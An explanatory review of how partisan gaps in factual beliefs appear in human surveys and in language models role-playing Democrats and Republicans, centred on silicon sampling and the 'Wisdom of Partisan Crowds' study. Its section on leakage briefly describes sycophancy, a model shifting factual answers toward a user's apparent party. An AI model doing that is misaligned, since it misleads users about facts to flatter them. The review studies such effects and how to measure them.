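# Partisan gaps in factual beliefs when language models role-play Democrats and Republicans

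## What are partisan gaps in factual beliefs, and how do models play partisans?

A partisan gap in factual beliefs is the difference between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans to the same factual question. The American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of US voters, found a large gap in 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Interviewers asked whether unemployment had gotten better, stayed about the same or gotten worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had gotten better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The pattern flipped under Bill Clinton. In 1996 the federal deficit was falling steeply, from $255 billion in fiscal 1993 to $22 billion in fiscal 1997, yet just 25% of Republicans said it had decreased, compared with 39% of Democrats. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior,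 Sood and Khanna, 2015) cites both cases as examples of people's general tendency to report worse conditions when the other party holds the White House.

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show similar gaps when prompted to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. Researchers have seen this, for instance, in role-playing agents answering eight factual questions. The same model may well give the correct answer when a user asks without assigning it a party. Political scientists have spent two decades studying a similar puzzle in humans, asking whether people who give a wrong answer that favors their side actually believe it.

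### Facts, opinions and forecasts

Government statistics settle whether unemployment fell between 1980 and 1988, which is a question of fact. Whether Reagan's economic policies were worthwhile is a question of opinion, so we should expect partisans to disagree about it. Survey respondents don't always separate the two. According to *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, the Pew Research Center found in 2018 that Republicans and Democrats differed, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, over whether a statement was a fact or an opinion. People were more likely to call a statement a fact if they agreed with it.

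Forecasts differ from beliefs about the past because nobody knows the correct answer on the day of the survey. Two well-informed people may predict different inflation rates for next year because they expect different things from the government. Prior and colleagues accept that partisan differences about the future can be rational for this reason. The same reason can't justify a difference about how unemployment changed over the past eight years. Some of the newest experiments on partisan sincerity ask for forecasts, so applying their results to factual beliefs requires some care.

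### Measuring the gap

The simplest way to measure a partisan gap is to subtract the percentage of one party that gives an answer from the percentage of the other party that gives it. Among strong partisans in 1988, the gap on unemployment was roughly 50 percentage points. When a question has several answer options or asks for a number, researchers can place the answers on a scale from most Republican-friendly to most Democratic-friendly and subtract one party's average from the other's. This measures how far apart the parties are, but not whether either is right. On the 1996 deficit question, for example, most people in both parties didn't know that the deficit had fallen.

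Prior and colleagues used a measure that takes the correct answer into account. They classified each answer as correct, a congenial error (one that makes the respondent's party look better) or an uncongenial error (one that makes it look worse). George W. Bush was president during both of their surveys, so a Republican who underestimated unemployment made a congenial error, and a Democrat who did the same made an uncongenial one. Partisan bias is the percentage of answers that are congenial errors minus the percentage that are uncongenial errors. Ignorance tends to cancel out, because people who guess without regard to party should make both kinds of error about equally often. In ordinary survey conditions, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial, a bias of 11.5 points.

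Such a number is harder to interpret. On the traditional view, partisans take in news that favors their side, discount the rest, and end up with different beliefs. Psychologists call the general process motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion that suits one's identity. A rival explanation is expressive responding, in which people answer to show loyalty to their party rather than to report what they believe. In a middle case, respondents are neither lying nor reporting a settled belief. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, point out that political scientists widely accept that many respondents have no prior belief about the question and construct an answer on the spot. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate, remembers that a Republican is president, and infers that unemployment must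 be high.

### Paying people to be right

If partisans know more than their answers suggest, rewarding them for accuracy should bring the two sides' answers closer together. Two research teams published tests of this idea in the same journal in 2015.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments, one inside a large national election survey in 2008 and one in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some respondents answered factual questions in the usual way, while others could earn a small sum for each correct answer. The journalist Browne (2024) writes in *Is that a fact?* that the topics included unemployment, economic growth and climate change, and that the payments cut the partisan gap by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. Those percentages cover only the questions that showed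 a gap in the first place.

In the second experiment, some respondents could also earn a smaller amount by answering "don't know". Suppose a correct answer pays 10 cents and "don't know" pays 3. A respondent who thinks the party line has a one-in-five chance of being right can expect 2 cents from it, so she does better to answer "don't know". If only correct answers pay, she has no reason to hold back, and the party line may be as good a guess as any other. When Bullock and colleagues added the payment for "don't know", the gap shrank further and more people chose that answer. So part of the gap that remained when only correct answers paid came from partisan guessing, and many respondents were evidently aware that they didn't know the answer.

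Prior and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 618 people in autumn 2004 and 1,511 in spring 2008. Each person answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt, the share of Americans without health insurance and the share liable for the estate tax. A time limit on each question made it harder to look up answers. A random group in each survey earned money for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Across both surveys, payment lowered partisan bias from 11.5 points to 6.1.

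Another group in the 2008 survey received no extra payment but read a short on-screen appeal, which explained that the questions had right and wrong answers and asked respondents to be as accurate as they could. The appeal worked as well as payment. Bias was 9.9 points in the comparison group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal. A few sentences could hardly have taught anyone the unemployment rate, so the respondents must already have been able to give a less partisan answer.

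Prior and colleagues had two other findings that bear on simulated partisans. When they named President Bush in the questions for half of the 2008 sample, bias rose and the effect of the payments and appeals fell by about half, although the sample was too small to establish the second change firmly. Without payments or appeals, the respondents who knew most about politics were also the most biased. Payments and appeals erased that pattern, so the well-informed had apparently been giving partisan answers because they knew which answers were partisan.

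The estimates from these experiments are noisy. The 5.4-point fall in bias has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or quite a bit larger. The experiments also can't distinguish people who misreport a fact they know from people who guess lazily until money gives them a reason to think. Prior and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the survey result as "a mix of what partisans know" and what they would like to be true.

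Browne describes two later studies with similar findings. In late 2021, Seth Emblem asked 300 Americans updated versions of the questions and new ones on subjects of misinformation campaigns, such as vaccine efficacy. Emblem found that payment narrowed the gaps most on the new subjects. Mike Farjam and Giangiacomo Bravo asked 900 Americans about climate change and about race and crime. They concluded that partisans' beliefs about the data may be closer together than their stated attitudes. This pattern was clear for climate change but not significant for race and crime.

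### Evidence that much of the gap is sincere

In the 2015 experiments, a good part of the gap remained even when participants were paid, and later researchers have often found that payment changes answers less. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, offered payment for correct answers and let people search for information before each question. Their topics included climate change, gun sales, crime by immigrants and voter fraud. Payment reduced the partisan divide by about a third, which some economists read as evidence of cheerleading. The other two thirds remained even though people had a reason to answer correctly and could look for the answers.

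Belief in political rumours seems even more persistent. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, ran several experiments to test whether people who endorse rumours only mean to express dislike of a politician. The rumours included the claim, popular among Republicans, that Barack Obama is a Muslim. Berinsky concludes in the subtitle that this expressive responding has "limited prevalence".

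Democrats and Republicans swapped their views of the economy within months of Donald Trump's return to the presidency, which gave researchers a chance to try again. In April and May of 2025, Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, asked more than 2,800 adults to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, so nobody could look up the answers. Dolan (2025) reports in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* that among people who could not earn a bonus, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate difference. Among people who could earn $2 for a correct prediction, the gap was 0.38, and the change was too small to distinguish from chance. People offered the bonus did try harder, taking longer and searching for information more often.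 Graham told Dolan that about 40% of the published estimates in this field show no clear effect.

However, *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) reports nearly the opposite from the same period. In September 2024 and again in March 2025, the researchers asked participants to forecast inflation over the coming year. Among those paid a flat fee, the Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% before the election to 11.6% after the inauguration, while the Republicans' fell from 6.0% to minus 2.1%, which would mean falling prices. The gap between the parties was about 70% smaller among participants who could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their forecast proved accurate. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement was cheap talk.

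Both experiments concern forecasts and recruited through the same online platform, so it is not obvious why their results differ. The larger reward may have mattered. Extreme forecasts also leave more room for payment to moderate them, and an expected inflation rate of minus 2% is fairly extreme. No single percentage describes how much of the partisan gap is sincere. Expressive responding is real, but it varies a good deal by topic and wording, and in most experiments it accounts for less than half of the gap that surveys measure.

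### Two things a simulation could copy

Anyone who builds a simulated Democrat has to decide what it should reproduce. It could give the answer a Democrat would give in a survey with nothing at stake, or it could reflect what that person believes, or at least what they would answer if paid to be correct. The two can differ a lot. In the surveys of Prior and colleagues, a simulation that perfectly matched the unpaid answers would have shown nearly twice the bias of respondents who were offered a dollar for a correct answer.

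Whether a model should reproduce people's survey answers or their beliefs depends on what it is used for. A pollster testing a questionnaire needs the survey answers, including any partisan cheerleading, while a researcher studying whether voters have noticed that unemployment fell needs the beliefs. Survey answers should be taken as seriously as beliefs. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, argue that the motive to express loyalty also drives political behaviour outside surveys, so a person who only half believes a partisan claim may still act on it.

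Models probably learn more from the answers partisans give in ordinary surveys than from those they give when paid to be accurate. Published polls record unpaid responses, and people who argue about the economy online rarely have money at stake. A simulated gap, the difference between a model's answers as a Democrat and as a Republican, could therefore match the polls closely and still exaggerate how far apart the parties' beliefs are. A researcher can easily add an accuracy appeal to the prompt, as Prior and colleagues added one to the survey screen. It is less clear what a change in the model's answers would mean, since in surveys the appeal works on people who have a belief they can report instead.

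### How a model plays a partisan

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, developers show it a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

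The training text comes from millions of authors who disagree with each other. It includes statistical releases, as well as campaign speeches and comment threads from both sides. Clues about the author help a model predict this text, so training rewards the model for using them. After an opening such as "As a lifelong Republican, I remember what Reagan did for jobs", a sentence about falling unemployment becomes more likely than it would be after a Democrat's opening. The model needs to predict what various people would write about the 1980s, which doesn't require it to hold one view of the decade.

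After this stage, the model is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of helpful replies and on ratings of its own output. The assistant's default answer is what it says when it has no persona and no information about the user. A base model plays a Democrat by continuing a text that a Democrat seems to have begun, while an assistant does so by following an instruction in the prompt. The assistant's further training can interfere with the role-play, so it may decline, add a correction, or portray a Democrat whose views are more consistent than those of most real Democrats.

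Researchers can let the model write out its answer or read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard procedure for the second method. The prompt contains the question, a list of lettered choices, and the word "Answer:". The researcher looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. If "A" has a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the model's survey response is 75% A and 25% B.

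If a model picks choice A because of its label, both as a Democrat and as a Republican, its simulated gap is zero regardless of what it has learned about the parties. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, without any persona, and found that the models favoured whichever choice was labelled A. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the choices, the base models' answers were close to an even split almost regardless of the question. Extra training as an assistant brought answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion weights. Even the newest of these models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, but the warning about method still applies.

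A persona is the identity that a prompt tells the model to adopt. It can be anything from a party label to a life story. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, used eight traits: race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, and whether the person discusses politics with family and friends. They wrote these in the first person and added the survey question after them. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, built a prompt with four parts: an instruction, the persona, up to three of the same respondent's earlier answers, and the new question with its choices. They also randomly varied the wording of the instruction and the persona and shuffled the order of the traits, since any one phrasing might skew the answers.

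### Silicon sampling

Silicon sampling uses a model with many personas in place of human respondents. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with GPT-3, a base model. According to Sun and colleagues, Argyle's team created one "silicon subject" for each human participant in the American National Election Study, gave it that person's demographic traits, and set it the same tasks. The silicon sample's responses had a correlation above 0.90 with the human responses. Each persona is a synthetic respondent, and a set of them costs far less than a national survey, which explains much of the interest that followed.

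Sun and colleagues tried to simulate survey respondents without using individual human records. They drew each trait at random from its distribution in the population, generated 5,441 synthetic respondents with GPT-3.5, and asked them about the 2020 presidential election. Across ten runs, Joe Biden's share was between 56.6% and 58.0%, compared with 58.9% among the human respondents. A sample with one persona per real person gave 55.6%. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the personas included party and ideology, so the prompts already contained much of the information needed to predict the vote. On ten other topics, including the state of the economy and climate change, the match was worse, and on average the mismatch was about twice as large for simulated Democrats as for simulated Republicans. An error in simulating just one party is enough to distort the simulated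 gap between the two.

By 2026, critics had moved from examining single answers to examining whole respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko asked whether each real person in a survey has a synthetic counterpart with a similar combination of answers to 100 questions. They divided the distance from humans to their nearest synthetic respondent by the distance from humans to their nearest fellow human. A score of 1 means the synthetic sample is as good as another human sample, and higher scores are worse. On the American National Election Study, six models scored between 1.28 and 1.37, while a crude generator that drew every answer independently scored 1.25. More capable models and longer answer histories helped in some cases, but no setting beat a simple statistical model that reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

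This is a somewhat bigger problem for simulating individual people than for studying partisan gaps. A partisan gap is the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers to one question, and a simulation could get both averages right even if none of its respondents resembled a real person. But such a simulation would not be reliable evidence of which Democrats are wrong about unemployment, or of what else those Democrats believe.

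### When the role is not a role

Leakage is a shift towards one party's typical answer when the model has not been asked to play a partisan. A chatbot told to play a strong Democrat from 1988 is following its instructions when it says that unemployment got worse. Saying the same to someone who only wanted to know about unemployment would be leakage.

Leakage could happen in three ways. First, if a user mentions voting Republican, or the assistant has stored this from an earlier chat, its account of the economy might shift in a Republican direction. This would be sycophancy, the tendency of models to adjust an answer to what the user seems to believe or want. Second, an earlier role in the conversation could affect later answers. For example, a user might ask for a Democratic activist's speech, then ask a plain question about the deficit. The speech is still part of the text from which the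 model predicts its next words, so it may influence the answer. Third, if developers train a model further on partisan writing or on many partisan role-plays, its weights change, which may affect its answers even in new conversations with users who have said nothing about politics.

To test whether the user's identity or an earlier role has shifted a model's answer, researchers can ask the same question in a fresh conversation and see whether the answer differs, and toward which party. Extra training can change the default answer itself, so its effect has to be measured against the model before that training, or against the facts. Comparing answers with the facts works for factual questions but not for opinion questions, because a factual question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asking, such as 5.5% for the unemployment rate in 1988.

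## Do role-played Democrats and Republicans give different factual answers?

In the most direct experiment on this question, simulated Democrats and Republicans gave different answers, but the differences were much smaller than those between real partisans, and one kind of prompt reversed their direction. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked simulated partisans eight factual questions, such as what the unemployment rate was when Barack Obama left office. They took the questions and procedure from a study of human partisans with the same title (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019), so the two sets of answers can be compared question by question.

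### The human experiment

Becker and colleagues studied echo chambers. When many people estimate a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, the average of their guesses is often close to the truth even if most of the guesses are poor. Researchers call this the wisdom of crowds. If people see the average and can then revise their guesses, the average often gets even closer to the truth. Theories of political polarization predicted that this would fail in single-party groups because members would reinforce each other's bias.

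In *Polarizing Echo Chambers Had an Unexpected Effect on Political Misinformation*, Sloat reports that 2,240 people took part in two online experiments, in groups made up of only Democrats or only Republicans. Participants answered a factual question, then twice saw their peers' average answer and could change their own. The questions included the US unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's administration (correct answer 4.9%), how much of each dollar of federal spending went to the Department of Defense in 2016 (15 cents), and about how many US soldiers were killed in Iraq between the 2003 invasion and the 2011 withdrawal (4,486).

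Members of both parties overestimated unemployment under Obama, and Republicans overestimated it more. Although people exchanged answers only within their own party, the exchange made both parties more accurate and brought their answers closer together. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports a 35% improvement in individual answers.

Joshua Becker, the lead author, cautioned that participants had a reason to be accurate, and that people who want to stir up controversy might behave differently. Expressive responding therefore probably explains less of the gap in this study than it would in an ordinary poll. But several questions name Obama or Donald Trump, and Prior and colleagues found that naming the president makes answers more partisan.

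### The same task for simulated partisans

Chuang and colleagues used two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-33B. They call the first ChatGPT, which it powered at the time, and the second was free for anyone to download. Each simulated participant, or agent, was a copy of the model with a persona and a memory of its earlier answers. Each group had 35 agents from one party, each connected to four others, and there were 12 groups per party.

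In the first round, each agent answered alone. In the second and third rounds, it received the average of its four neighbours' previous answers, with a reminder that these neighbours were all Democrats or all Republicans, and answered again. Across eight questions and three rounds, each version of the prompt produced 20,160 answers.

The researchers varied two things in the prompt, the first of which was the persona. A simple persona was a label, "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican". A detailed persona was a short biography written by GPT-4, which the researchers had asked to invent 35 varied adults per party, with leanings from weak to strong. For example, Isabella Johnson is a 67-year-old retired teacher from Portland, a strong Democrat and a birdwatcher. Alice Thompson is a 29-year-old epidemiologist and moderate Republican who believes in data-driven policies. Because these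 invented people don't correspond to individual participants in Becker's study, only the group averages are comparable.

The other variable was chain of thought. Some agents had to write out their reasoning step by step before giving a number, while the rest gave only the number.

All the agents were told they were playing a game in which a more accurate final answer would earn them more money, the same incentive the human participants had. Because every version of the prompt included this promise, the experiment can't show whether it affected the agents.

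### How the bias is calculated

The eight questions use different units, so Chuang and colleagues first express each group's average answer as a percentage distance from the truth. They call this the normalised group mean:

η = 100 × (x̄ − x*) / x*

Here x̄ is the average answer of the group's 35 members and x* is the true value. A result of 50 means that the group's answer was 50% too high. The partisan bias on a question is then

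β = (R − D) × s

where R and D are the normalised means of the Republican and Democratic groups, averaged over all groups and all three rounds. The last term, s, records which way humans differ. It is +1 if the normalised mean is higher for human Republicans and −1 if it is higher for human Democrats. A positive bias therefore means that the agents differ in the same direction as people do, and a negative one means that they differ in the opposite direction.

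Suppose Democratic agents estimate unemployment at 6.0% on average and Republican agents estimate it at 7.5%, when the true rate is 4.9%. The Democrats' normalised mean is 100 × (6.0 − 4.9) / 4.9, or 22.4. The Republicans' normalised mean is 100 × (7.5 − 4.9) / 4.9, or 53.1. Human Republicans also give higher answers to this question, so s is +1 and the bias is about 31 points.

Two of the questions have a negative true value. The number of unauthorized immigrants from Mexico, for instance, fell by 27.8% between 2007 and 2016. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the parties, so s is −1 there even though Republicans tend to give the higher estimate.

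This "partisan bias" is the partisan gap as a percentage of the true value, and it does not measure how close either party is to the truth. Prior and colleagues used the same name for a different measure, which counts errors that flatter one's own party. The overall figure is the average for five of the eight questions. It excludes the other three, including the one about soldiers, because the human data gave no reason to expect a partisan gap in a particular direction.

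### A small gap that can run backwards

The human participants had an average bias of 33.4 points. Chuang and colleagues report these averages for the agents:

| Model and persona | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, detailed persona | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT, party label only | −24.9 | −22.2 |
| Vicuna, detailed persona | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Vicuna, party label only | −0.1 | 3.9 |

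With detailed personas, ChatGPT and Vicuna both show a partisan gap in the same direction as humans, but less than a fifth as large. With only a party label, ChatGPT shows a large gap in the opposite direction. Vicuna doesn't, so short prompts don't always reverse the gap. But a researcher who started, as many naturally might, by testing only ChatGPT with the label "a typical Republican" would have found a large gap and got its direction wrong.

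The average of 5.2 looks weaker when we split it up. Chuang, Harlalka and colleagues (2024), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, the peer-reviewed conference version of the study, give the bias on each question for humans and for ChatGPT with detailed personas and no chain of thought:

| Question | True value | Humans | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, December 2016 | 4.9% | 23.4 | 3.9 |
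| Tax revenue as a share of the economy, 2010 | 14.6% | 12.0 | −7.1 |
| Military share of federal spending, 2016 | 15% | 37.7 | 25.8 |
| Change in unauthorized immigrants from Mexico, 2007–2016 | −27.8% | 79.8 | 3.2 |
| Change in the unemployment rate under Obama | −46% | 13.9 | 0.2 |

Nearly all of ChatGPT's bias comes from the military spending question. Its bias on the other four questions averages about zero, compared with 32 for humans. In ordinary units, human Republicans put the unemployment rate about 1.1 percentage points higher than human Democrats, while the simulated parties were about 0.2 points apart. On immigration, the human gap was 22 percentage points and the simulated gap was less than 1. On taxes, the simulated parties differed in the wrong direction.

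Chuang and colleagues describe the overall bias as statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 to 5.8. That interval reflects how much the result varies when the same model answers the same questions many times. It doesn't account for the choice of questions, which matters far more here. If the researchers had left out military spending, they would have found no human-like bias in this setting.

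Military spending may also explain why the bare label produced a reversal. Before training ChatGPT on human answers, the researchers recorded its answers without the detailed biographies, as a baseline. On military spending the bias was −78.0, meaning Republican agents put the military's share almost 12 cents in the dollar higher than Democratic agents did. Among humans, Democrats give higher estimates, perhaps because people who think the military gets too much money assume that it gets a lot. ChatGPT may have made a cruder connection, associating Republicans with support for the military and that support with a high estimate. This is only a guess, but if it is right, a model's answers can reflect what a party stands for without reflecting what its supporters believe about the facts.

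The study never tests the model as an ordinary assistant without a party. We therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT would have given the correct unemployment rate by default and moved away from it in the role, or whether its answer would have been uncertain even without the role. On average, ChatGPT's role-playing groups were off by roughly 50 to 70% of the true value, compared with 80 to 120% for the human groups.

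### Did the researchers tell the agents which way to lean?

An appendix to the 2023 paper lists "induced partisanship" statements. For the unemployment questions, they tell a Democratic agent that it believes Obama did a good job of reducing unemployment, and a Republican agent that it believes he did a poor job. Similar pairs cover taxes, military spending and immigration. Another appendix gives the full prompt, which has a slot for these statements right after the persona. If every agent had received them, the bias of 5.2 would show little more than the model following the statements in its prompt.

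The agents behind that figure most likely received no hint. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating LLM Agent Group Dynamics against Human Group Dynamics* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), treats the statements as a separate condition, which the researchers tried only with the bare party labels. It also states that its most human-like result, from ChatGPT with detailed personas and no chain of thought, came from agents without the statements. The revised paper dropped this condition from its results but kept the appendix. Its text still mentions six experimental settings, although its main table has four for each model.

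The hints barely changed the bias among agents with a bare party label and no chain of thought (from −16.7 to −15.6), but changed it from −12.0 to 3.3 among those that reasoned step by step. An opinion about Obama's record seems to have affected the agent's number only when the agent could write out the connection between them. As printed in the appendix, the immigration hint for Republican agents is faulty. It repeats the sentence about the military budget instead of saying something about immigrants.

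These figures are not on the same scale as the later ones because the formula for bias changed. In the first version, Chuang and colleagues subtracted one party's error from the other's, ignoring whether each party guessed too high or too low. If Democrats guess 20% too low and Republicans 20% too high, the first formula gives a bias of zero and the revised one gives a gap of 40 points. The human bias was 10.7 in the first version and 33.4 in the revised one, but the versions also excluded different shares of human answers as extreme, 0.6% in the first and 8.4% in the revised one. The revised formula is better because it measures the difference between the parties' answers, which is what a partisan gap is.

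### A chain-of-thought effect that doesn't add up

Chuang and colleagues also write that chain of thought raised the partisan bias by 13.64 points across both models and both kinds of persona (confidence interval 12.48 to 14.78), but the average increase in their own table is only about 1.6 points. The discrepancy is important because the larger figure would suggest that a model becomes more partisan when it thinks in character. In the table, chain of thought changed the bias by −1.9 points for ChatGPT with detailed personas and by +2.7 with bare labels. For Vicuna, the changes were +1.3 and +4.1.

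Weighting the settings differently can't explain the discrepancy, because the largest of the four changes is only 4.1 points. The table is probably not at fault either, because the same simple averaging almost exactly reproduces another number the paper reports, the 15.48-point increase in bias from detailed personas compared with bare labels.

The 13.64 may come from the condition that the researchers dropped. In the first version, when agents with the induced statements could see their peers' answers, their bias was 4.8 with chain of thought and −24.2 without it, a difference of 29 points. Including such results would raise the average considerably. But the published tables aren't enough to confirm this, and the conference version still reports 13.64.

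For now, 1.6 is the better estimate, but it obscures differences between settings. Chain of thought made the agents slightly less partisan in the setting that Chuang and colleagues consider most human-like, ChatGPT with detailed personas.

### What discussion did to the answers

Chuang and colleagues tested whether the agents, like Becker's participants, would become more accurate after seeing their peers' answers. They measured how far each group's average was from the truth in the first and third rounds, again as a percentage of the true value. The human groups' error fell by 33.2 points. For ChatGPT with detailed personas, the error fell by 7.6 points without chain of thought and 1.1 points with it. Vicuna's groups showed no clear improvement in any setting.

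People in a biased group can improve by looking at each other's answers because those who start close to the truth tend to revise less. Imagine that four people guess an unemployment rate of 5, 9, 10 and 12%, when the truth is 4.9%. Their average is 9%. If all four move halfway towards it, the average stays at 9%. But if the person who said 5% keeps that answer while the others move, the new answers are 5, 9, 9.5 and 10.5%, and the average falls to 8.5%.

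Chuang and colleagues tested for this pattern by calculating whether agents with larger initial errors revised their answers more, after adjusting for how far each agent was from its neighbours' average. They found it on the questions where ChatGPT's groups improved, but not on the others. On military spending, the correlation was only 0.04, and the groups' error grew by 11.5 points. So, like human crowds, the groups of agents improved when their less accurate members revised more, but this happened less often among agents.

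As with the partisan bias, one question dominates the average. Discussion reduced the agents' error by 71.2 points on the number of US soldiers killed in Iraq, but their error rose by about 1.5 points on average across the other seven questions. The soldiers question also accounts for much of the human improvement. The human groups' error fell by 183.2 points on that question and by almost 12 points on average across the others.

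Some of the agents' improvement may not have come from discussion. The first version of the paper included control groups, which answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimates. With detailed personas and no chain of thought, the error fell by 7.9 points in groups with discussion and by 2.0 points in the control groups. With chain of thought, it hardly changed in groups with discussion but fell by 10.7 points in the control groups. These numbers are rough because there were only four control groups per party, but they suggest that seeing the neighbours' averages sometimes kept agents from reaching a better answer. The later versions report no control groups.

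Chuang and colleagues combine the two results in a "human likeness index", which adds the partisan bias to the reduction in error. Humans score 66.5 and the best agents score 12.8. The index is a poor guide to a simulation's realism because it has no upper limit, so agents with three times the human bias would score as more human-like than humans.

### Training the model on human answers

As well as prompting ChatGPT, Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further, on the answers of Becker's participants. They trained one model on the Democrats' answers and another on the Republicans'. For both models, they used four of the questions for training (military spending, immigration, the change in unemployment and soldiers killed in Iraq) and held back the other four as a test.

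On the questions used in training, the bias went from −26.7 to 28.5, compared with 43.8 for humans. The correction on immigration was especially large, from −3.5 to 67.3. It would have been surprising if training on the human answers had not had some such effect. The test questions are more interesting, and there the bias rose from 2.2 to 17.9, almost exactly the human figure of 17.7. (The running text of the paper gives it as −14.1, evidently a slip, since that is the change in error.)

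The match is less convincing than it looks. The researchers discarded 29.9% of the models' answers to the test questions as too extreme, compared with 8.6% of human answers and none of the models' answers before the training. Many of the discarded answers were negative unemployment rates, which are impossible. As many as 84.5% of the answers to the question about the unemployment rate in December 2016 were below zero. The models probably learned to give negative answers from a similar training question about how much unemployment had changed under Obama, to which 46.9% of the human answers were negative.

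Only two of the four test questions, those on the unemployment rate and taxes, have an expected partisan direction. The figure of 17.9 is therefore an average of two numbers, one of which was calculated after a great many answers had been discarded. The unemployment question is also not very new to the model, which had just learned what Democrats and Republicans say about unemployment under the same president. Fine-tuning clearly can give a model a large partisan gap in the same direction as the human one, which the prompts in this study failed to do. It is still unclear whether the gap carries over to unrelated facts, and questions about climate or crime would test this better than another question about the economy under Obama.

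### Two models from 2023

Both models are now very old for the field, and it is hard to say how newer ones would differ. Newer models may recall the unemployment rate more accurately and give the correct figure whatever their role, which would shrink the simulated gap, or they may better imitate what a strong Republican would have guessed, which would widen it. ChatGPT's reversal on military spending looks like a crude association that a stronger model would avoid, but that also needs testing. Neither 5.2 nor −24.9 should be taken as an estimate for today's assistants.

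Repeating the experiment would take little computing time, since Chuang and colleagues ran all of the Vicuna groups in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. A new version should ask each model the questions without a persona, as a baseline for the partisan answers. It should also use many more questions, because only five counted towards the bias, and one of them, about the military budget, was enough to produce the main result.

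## How do the gaps look on the economy, climate, crime and health?

Researchers have tested simulated partisans far more on climate and COVID-19 than on crime or the current state of the economy. On COVID-19, a model usually put Democrats and Republicans on the correct sides of policy debates but did worse on the few factual questions. On climate, newer models give different estimates of how concerned conservatives are. The gaps between real Democrats and Republicans on crime and the economy can reverse when the presidency changes parties. These subjects would therefore show whether a model's picture of the parties is out of date, but nobody seems to have run that test yet.

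### The economy

The inflation forecasts that Rholes and Wabitsch collected show how quickly a partisan gap can reverse. Republicans expected higher inflation than Democrats did before the 2024 election, but after Donald Trump's return, Democrats' forecasts were higher by nearly 14 percentage points. Official annual inflation was 2.4% in both survey months, September 2024 and March 2025. Trump's promised tariffs may have given Democrats some reason to worry, but they can't explain why Republicans began to expect falling prices. Pew Research Center's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes Americans' ratings of the economy as largely negative overall, but Republicans' views as still improving.

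A model's training text ends on a date called its training cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is in the summer of 2024. The text then includes more than three years of Republicans complaining about prices under Joe Biden, and nothing Republicans said after Trump returned to office. If a researcher asks the model in 2026 to play a Republican and forecast inflation, it may well give the pessimistic forecast Republicans gave in 2024. The simulated partisan gap would then be the reverse of the real one, even though the model had accurately learned what Republicans used to say.

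The training text also covers earlier presidencies, so the model could have learned the more general pattern that people think the economy is worse under the other party's president. If so, mentioning the current president in the prompt might be enough to reverse the gap. A researcher could test this by asking the same personas the same question twice, changing only the president. The unemployment questions that Chuang and colleagues gave their agents can't test this because they all concern the Obama years.

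Nobody appears to have published a study of inflation forecasts by partisan personas. The closest study is *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, in which three Bank of England economists, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), had a version of GPT-3.5 answer as British households. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before prices surged. The economists simulated respondents to the November 2022 and February 2023 rounds of the Bank's quarterly survey, when inflation was near its peak. They gave each persona a gender, age, income, housing type, social class and region.

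The prompt also listed price rises for February 2023: 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and about 5% for everything else. The model then chose the overall price rise from a list of ranges. The official figure was 9.2%, far above the average of 2.6% between 1989 and the model's cut-off.

With those figures in the prompt, the model's answers followed both the survey averages and the official statistics over short horizons. It also reproduced some differences between income groups and social classes, and like real households it was especially sensitive to food prices. But its answers matched those of individual respondents poorly, and Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model has no consistent understanding of how consumer price inflation works.

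So a model can give reasonable answers about an economy it has never read about if the prompt supplies the facts. This doesn't show that a partisan gap would flip, because the personas had no party. A researcher could easily adapt the design to test this by giving a simulated Democrat and a simulated Republican the same price figures and varying only who is president. If the prompt names the president, the human survey used for comparison should too, since naming the president makes people's answers more partisan.

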